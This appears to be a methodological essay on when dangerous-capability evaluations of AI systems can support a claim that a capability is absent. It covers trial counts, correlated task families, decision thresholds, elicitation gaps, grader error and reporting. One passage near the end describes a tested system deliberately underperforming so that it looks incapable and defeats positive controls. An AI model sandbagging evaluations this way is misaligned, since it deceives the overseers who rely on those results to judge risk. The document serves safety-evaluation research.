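Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, treat a negative claim as a one-sided hypothesis test. The evaluator starts by assuming that the success rate is at least p₀, and declares the capability absent only if the results would be improbable under that assumption. If a system fails all n independent trials, the condition is

$$(1-p_0)^n\le 0.05$$

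For a threshold of 0.10, this takes 29 trials with no successes, or 46 with at most one. Ten failures in ten trials can't support the claim at this threshold, because a system with a success rate of 0.10 fails ten times in a row 35% of the time. The lowest threshold they can support is 0.26.

The *power* of the test is the chance that it confirms absence when the true rate is below the threshold. If the true rate is 0.02, the 29-trial test confirms absence only 56% of the time, because a single success is enough to prevent it. The 46-trial test does so 77% of the time. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published results and found that several widely cited negative findings are underpowered at the thresholds that the accompanying policy claims imply.

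They also offer a sequential version, which needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is truly absent. After every trial, it compares two hypotheses, such as a success rate of 0.01 and one of 0.10. Each failure multiplies the likelihood ratio in favor of the lower rate by 0.99/0.90, or 1.1, and each success divides it by ten. If the evaluator declares absence when the ratio reaches 20, the risk of doing so wrongly is at most 5%. Reaching 20 takes 32 failures in a row, and a single success adds about 24 more. A system with a true rate of 0.01 passes at the 32nd trial 72% of the time, while the fixed test with one permitted success always takes 46 trials.

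Testing several capabilities raises the chance of at least one false claim of absence. The Bonferroni correction, one of two the paper covers, divides the 5% by the number of capabilities, so five capabilities would need 44 failures each. A developer who claims only that all five are absent doesn't need the correction, because that claim is false only if a test has missed a capability that is present.

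All these guarantees require independent trials. Suppose the evaluator makes ten attempts at each family in turn, and 10% of families are wholly solvable while the rest are wholly unsolvable. If the first four families are all unsolvable, the sequential test declares absence after two attempts at the fourth. This happens 66% of the time, even though the nominal risk was 5%.

### Twenty-eight attempts or twenty-eight families

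With a uniform prior and no successes in n independent units, the probability that the rate exceeds 0.10 is 0.9ⁿ⁺¹, which first drops below 5% when n is 28. If the families are identical, each attempt is an independent unit and 28 attempts are enough. If each family is all-or-nothing, only the first attempt at each family adds information, so the evaluator needs 28 families.

The table gives the number of families needed for a bound below 0.10 when the system never succeeds. The two middle columns use the beta model with the intraclass correlation fixed.

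| Attempts per family | Identical families | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.5 | All-or-nothing families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| 3 | 10 | 11 | 16 | 28 |
| 10 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 28 |

The first row is the same throughout because the spread between families has no effect when each family gets one attempt. A single attempt at a randomly drawn family succeeds with probability μ, however the rates vary. So an evaluator with 28 families can bound the population mean without any prior on the spread, and whether to fix the spread doesn't matter for that bound. The evaluator still needs the spread for claims about an untested family, and can't estimate it from single attempts.

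Lower thresholds soon become unreachable. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives medical reviewers the rule of three, under which the upper limit after n trials without an event is about 3/n. A threshold of 0.01 therefore requires about 300 independent units, and a threshold of 0.0001 about 30,000. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) reviews eight safety test suites, the largest with 2,100 items, and argues that for sufficiently rare harms developers should stop enlarging benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

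Deciding what counts as a unit often takes judgement. In *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), an AI evaluator produced no false positives across 20 physical components, which gives an upper limit of 0.139 on the false-positive rate. That was below the tolerance of 0.20 chosen in advance, so the result counted as safe. Dividing the same data into 54 finer units lowers the limit to 0.054. Had the tolerance been 0.10, the verdict would have depended on the choice of unit. Kaur gives a more extreme case from red-teaming, in which experts try to make a model misbehave. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, each adapted to the last reply, has run one trial. A second trial requires starting again with another operator or random seed.

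The same problem arises in veterinary surveys of herds. A French programme that sampled animals without regard to herds may have missed the bluetongue virus between 2013 and 2015. In *Preparation for a potential outbreak of bluetongue virus in Ireland*, Casey-Bryars, Tratalos and colleagues (2025) instead set the number of herds and the number of animals per herd separately. They plan to test nine animals in each of 62 herds to detect a virus that has reached 5% of herds and infected 30% of the animals in them. If 30% of a herd is infected, testing nine animals will detect the virus 96% of the time.

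An evaluator could borrow this design by defining a dangerous family as one where the system succeeds in at least 30% of attempts. Nine attempts would reveal such a family 96% of the time. If the system failed all nine attempts at each of 30 families, the 95% upper bound on the share of dangerous families would be just under 0.10. Repeated attempts help here because one attempt would miss most families that the system can solve only occasionally.

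### New families or more attempts

An evaluator estimating the population mean should attempt every available family once before repeating any. With five families and a correlation of 0.5, the evaluator would need about 200 attempts at each family, or 1,000 in all, to reach the same bound as one attempt at each of 28 families.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured how much repeating the same tasks can narrow an interval. They ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. For about 80% of problems, a model either passed or failed all five runs. Compared with a single run, unlimited repetition would therefore narrow the interval by only 14% for the median model, and by 23% at most. These figures come from one benchmark at a low temperature setting (which makes outputs less random), so repetition may help more elsewhere.

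The rule needs an adjustment when evaluators have to pay experts to write each new family. Zhou and colleagues derive the number of attempts that minimizes the variance for a given budget. Applied to families, it is

$$n^*=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2}\cdot\frac{\text{cost of a new family}}{\text{cost of an attempt}}}$$

where the first ratio compares the variance within families with the variance between them. With a correlation of 0.5 that ratio is 1, so if writing a family costs as much as 25 attempts, the best number is five attempts per family. With a correlation of 0.1 it is 15. Beyond that number, the money buys more precision as new families.

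Nobody knows the correlation before the evaluation. An analyst who assumes it is low will run many attempts on few families and then have too few families to discover the mistake. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the opposite problem for repeated runs of a task. If all the runs of a task agree, one run is enough, but someone who makes only one run can't tell whether the others would have agreed. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three runs per problem to estimate the components of the variance, then spending the rest of the budget on new problems. The same plan suits families if the pilot covers more than a handful of them.

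### When a wide interval should trigger precautions

Requiring the upper bound to be below the threshold makes a wide interval count against release. Whether this is sensible depends on what each mistake costs. Let L be the cost of false reassurance, which is releasing a system whose rate exceeds the threshold, divided by the cost of a false alarm, which is delaying or restricting a system whose rate doesn't. If P is the posterior probability of exceeding the threshold, release has the lower expected cost when PL is below 1−P, or

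$$P<\frac{1}{1+L}$$

Kaur derives an equivalent rule in terms of odds. The usual 5% limit is therefore right for someone who considers false reassurance 19 times as bad as a false alarm. Kaur gives the example of a regulator who considers it 100 times as bad, which implies a limit of about 1%.

With fifty failures across five families and a threshold of 0.10, the prior chosen before the evaluation largely determines whether release is justified over a wide range of L. If the analyst fixes the spread at zero, release is justified unless L exceeds about 215. Giving all-or-nothing families a prior weight of 1% lowers that limit to about 21, and a weight of 10% lowers it to under 3.

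But a rule that demands precautions whenever the interval is wide can make the evaluation pointless. With five all-or-nothing families, the upper bound can't be below 0.39, even for a system with no dangerous ability. If the threshold is 0.10, every system fails and the developer has to add precautions whatever the results. An evaluator can check for this in advance by calculating the bound for the best possible result. If that bound is above the threshold, the evaluation needs more families, or the developer should adopt the precautions without claiming that the results required them.

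Many published frameworks don't allow such a calculation. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, a forum post, criticizes OpenAI for writing that its models were "on the cusp" of its high-risk threshold in biology without explaining what results would have changed its mind. In the HiBayES paper, AISI makes a related criticism of frameworks built on point thresholds. If the threshold is 25% correct, a score of 24.9% counts as harmless and one of 25.1% as dangerous, though the difference could easily be noise. AISI proposes comparing the posterior interval with the threshold instead.

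That proposal still has a sharp cut-off, since an upper bound of 24.9% would pass and one of 25.1% would fail. Any yes-or-no decision has a cut-off, but using probabilities lets the developer set it where the expected harm from wrongly passing a model equals the expected harm from wrongly failing it. With a standard error of five percentage points, scores of 24.9% and 25.1% give probabilities of about 49% and 51% that the true rate is above 25%. Both probabilities are far above a 5% limit, so both scores would fail.

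According to *Section 2*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the February 2026 version of Anthropic's safety policy puts less emphasis on binary thresholds and more on overall risk assessments. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* recommends that Anthropic instead replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. An overall assessment can take account of evidence that success rates don't capture. But without a number to compare it with, an upper bound can't determine the decision, and a critic can't tell whether a higher bound should have changed it.

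AISI argues that confidence in an inability argument, the claim that a system is too weak to be dangerous, should decrease as results approach the threshold. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, give a reason based on a theoretical model of testing. They estimate danger by the most severe level that any test detects, which can understate the true level but never overstate it. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level, the chance of missing a crossing is highest just past the threshold and falls exponentially as the system moves further beyond it.

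A model safety framework from METR (2025), based on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, calls for "appropriate safety margins". An upper bound can provide part of that margin because it is further above the estimate when evidence is scarce. A developer who also lowers the threshold to allow for sampling error counts the same uncertainty twice, but a lower threshold may still be sensible to allow for errors that the interval leaves out.

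### What no hyperprior repairs

A hierarchical model estimates uncertainty from differences between families, so it can't detect an error that affects every family in the same way. Suppose an evaluator starts with even odds that a system has a capability that any adequate test would reveal, and a 20% chance that the software around the model is too poor to reveal it. However many times the system fails, the probability that it has the capability can't drop below 0.1/0.6, or about 17%. Adding more families doesn't help, because the same poor software would hide the capability in all of them.

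Weak elicitation of this kind has produced very large errors. Barnett and Thiergart describe a 2024 case in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the buffer overflow vulnerabilities in a standard test. With better scaffolding, the same model exploited 71% in one attempt and 100% when allowed several. An interval based on the first result would have been far too low, whatever prior was used for the spread. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can show what a system can do but can't put an upper bound on its capabilities.

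For misuse, that conclusion is stronger than it needs to be, since an evaluator only has to be better than the attackers at drawing out the capability, and may have access to fine-tuning that they lack. A positive control can also provide some evidence. Kaur recommends running the same procedure on a reference model known to have the capability. If the procedure reveals the capability in that model nine times out of ten, failing to find it in the model being tested is much stronger evidence that it is absent than if the procedure reveals it one time in ten. She points out that developers often build such models but rarely publish the detection rate.

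A control is less useful if the tested system underperforms on purpose. If the reference model cooperates but the new one doesn't, the measured detection rate will be too high. Deliberate underperformance is also hard to see in the results, because a system that deliberately fails every task produces the same uniform failures as one that can't do them. Barnett and Thiergart report that some researchers propose fine-tuning to bring out hidden capabilities, but argue that this works only where humans can supply examples of success.

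The tasks themselves may be unrepresentative. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, explain that failure on a test task is reassuring only if success on it is necessary for the dangerous task. If an attacker can avoid the skill being tested, the upper bound for the test task does not apply to the dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators could sometimes justify assuming that success on the test task is necessary for human misuse, but they see no clear way to justify this for systems that act on their own.

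Grading adds another source of error. If a grader misses 30% of real successes and never invents any, an upper bound of 0.10 on the rate of recorded successes becomes 0.14 for real ones. False positives inflate the recorded rate. A grader that wrongly passes 5% of failures would record at least one success in a run of 28 failures 76% of the time. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) builds these error rates into the test for safety and makes the test stricter when evaluators have few human-checked grades from which to estimate them. The test's remaining power depends on the system as well as the grader, since a system far below the threshold can pass even with a mediocre grader.

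Sometimes there are no failures left to analyse. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's autonomy evaluations. Anthropic therefore based its claim that the model couldn't easily replace entry-level researchers mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The claim may still be right, but its uncertainty has little to do with the spread between task families.

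### What a report should state

A claim that a capability is absent needs enough detail for a reader to recalculate the bound under a different assumption. Kaur examined nine public documents from frontier developers and found only one binary harm rate with an exact numerator and denominator. None of the documents gave the information about clustering needed for the recalculation. The older card for Claude 2 reported harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts, with five responses sampled per prompt. A reader can calculate the rate per prompt but not the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience.

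The table shows how a developer could report the fifty failures. It applies to one system in one scaffold, and the target quantity is the population mean.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Families and attempts | 5 families, 10 attempts each, no successes in any family |
| Threshold, chosen in advance | 0.10 |
| Prior for the mean | uniform |
| Bound if families are identical | 0.057, with a 0.5% chance of exceeding the threshold |
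| Bound if the correlation is 0.5 | 0.19, with a 21% chance |
| Bound if families are all-or-nothing | 0.39, with a 53% chance |
| Correlation at which the claim fails | about 0.18 |

The last entry is the most useful to a critic. The claim that the rate is below 0.10 holds only if the intraclass correlation between attempts in a family is below about 0.18. The developer then has to defend that number with results from other models or larger suites. A developer who uses a full hierarchical model should also give the hyperprior and the range of success rates across families that it implies.

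Along with the counts, the evaluator should report how it selected the families and when testing stopped, since a sequential test and a fixed one can end with the same results for different reasons. Barnett and Thiergart would also require developers to publish and justify their assumptions about threats, test tasks and elicitation, to have outside experts review them, and to halt development if the justification is inadequate. A regulator who considers a halt too strict could still refuse to accept a claim of absence until the developer has supplied the list of assumptions.
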